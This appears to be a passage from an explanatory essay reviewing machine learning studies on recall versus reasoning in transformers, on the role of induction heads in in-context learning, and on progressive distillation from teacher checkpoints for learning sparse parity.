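*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tried to disable recall and reasoning separately in Qwen2.5-7B. The study identified the layers, attention heads and units that responded differently to recall and reasoning questions, then switched off each group.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
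|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This would be good evidence that the finished model can reason without its recall machinery, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions were also poor tests of reasoning. In one, the model is told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and has to say which continent Paris is in, which it could answer from memory. Puzzles about translating into Chickasaw, a language the model had probably seen little of, were more demanding.

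Fartale and colleagues found three layers that consistently specialised in reasoning, and two of them were near the start of the network. This fits poorly with their conclusion that early layers mainly handle recall and later ones reasoning.

### Skills that fade during training

Research on in-context learning illustrates why cuts to a finished model can't show what it needed in order to learn.

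*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) examines two kinds of attention head in 12 language models. Induction heads do the copying in an induction circuit. Function-vector heads represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads reduced accuracy on such tasks no more than removing random heads did.

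Induction therefore looks irrelevant to the finished skill, but it may have mattered earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. If so, induction would be a step that was later discarded, and no experiment on the finished model could detect its earlier role.

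Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model and leaving out of the loss any token that it could predict by copying from an earlier pair. For example, once "Harry Potter" had appeared in a passage, predicting "Potter" after a later "Harry" did not count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

The model became much worse at copying, with 66% lower accuracy than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. In a shorter control run, excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying. Yet the model learned tasks that require more than copying at about the same time as the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt did not contain the answer, it averaged 22.1% on these tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

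Strong induction therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, even though it comes earlier in learning. A weaker form might still be necessary, because Şahin and colleagues reduced copying without eliminating it. Their main comparison also used only one run of each kind.

A skill can also disappear while its parts remain in use. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer transformer learned to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labelled characters, then another example of one of them for the model to label. The model first learned to find the matching character and copy its label. Later it switched to memorising each character's usual label and picking that label from the two in the sequence.

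By the end of training, the model no longer used the first method. But the second-layer heads that copied labels as part of that method had barely changed, and only the first layer had taken on a new role. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions still used the first method.

The first method to emerge also depended on the second. In this experiment, the first could emerge quickly only because the second was slowly developing alongside it and the two shared the same heads.

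### Learning from an unfinished teacher

A finished teacher model's outputs may no longer contain the steps that made its skill learnable. Progressive distillation addresses this by having the student imitate successive checkpoints from the teacher's training, ending with the finished model.

*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied why this helps. The task was to compute the parity of 6 bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. The teacher's accuracy rose suddenly between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. A student that imitated a checkpoint from the middle of this rise, and then the finished teacher, reached 100% accuracy. Students given a checkpoint from the beginning or end of the rise did not reach 100%.

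The middle checkpoint was useful because of its errors. A perfect parity is uncorrelated with any single bit, so the finished teacher's outputs give no more help than the correct labels. Partway through learning, however, the teacher's outputs also contain simpler terms,

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₆x₆,

where x₁ to x₆ are the relevant bits. The corresponding terms for irrelevant bits are much smaller. The student can therefore detect each relevant bit separately, as it could with the easier terms of a staircase function.

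Panigrahi and colleagues proved that when the answer depends on k of d input bits, a student given one suitable intermediate checkpoint of its teacher needs a number of examples that grows roughly as 2^k d². A student given only the finished, nearly perfect teacher needs at least about d^(k−1). For 6 relevant bits out of 100, ignoring constants and the desired accuracy, the formulas give 640,000 examples with the checkpoint and 10 billion without it.

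The teacher's errors do count as a discarded step, since they help the student learn but aren't part of the finished skill. They help by revealing which bits matter, and the finished network still uses that information. The student can also get this information without seeing the errors. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, Gupta and Karmalkar (2025) found it in the finished teacher's first layer, where the weights on relevant bits are larger than the others. They trained the student's first layer to match random combinations of the teacher's first-layer activity, then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. This student learned the parity, while a student trained only on the outputs had failed to learn it after two million examples.

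Both methods also helped with ordinary language. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained models to fill in missing words from Wikipedia and books, the teacher relied on nearby words early in training and on wider context later. Students that followed its checkpoints predicted the missing words more accurately than those that learned only from the finished teacher. Gupta and Karmalkar found a similar advantage on Wikipedia text when the student learned from the finished teacher's layers one after another. These experiments used fixed training budgets, so they support only the claim about speed.

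The same effect may partly explain why pruning did better than distillation in the comparisons by Michaud and colleagues. The student networks were trained only on the finished teacher's outputs, whereas a pruned network starts with some of the original's internal layers.
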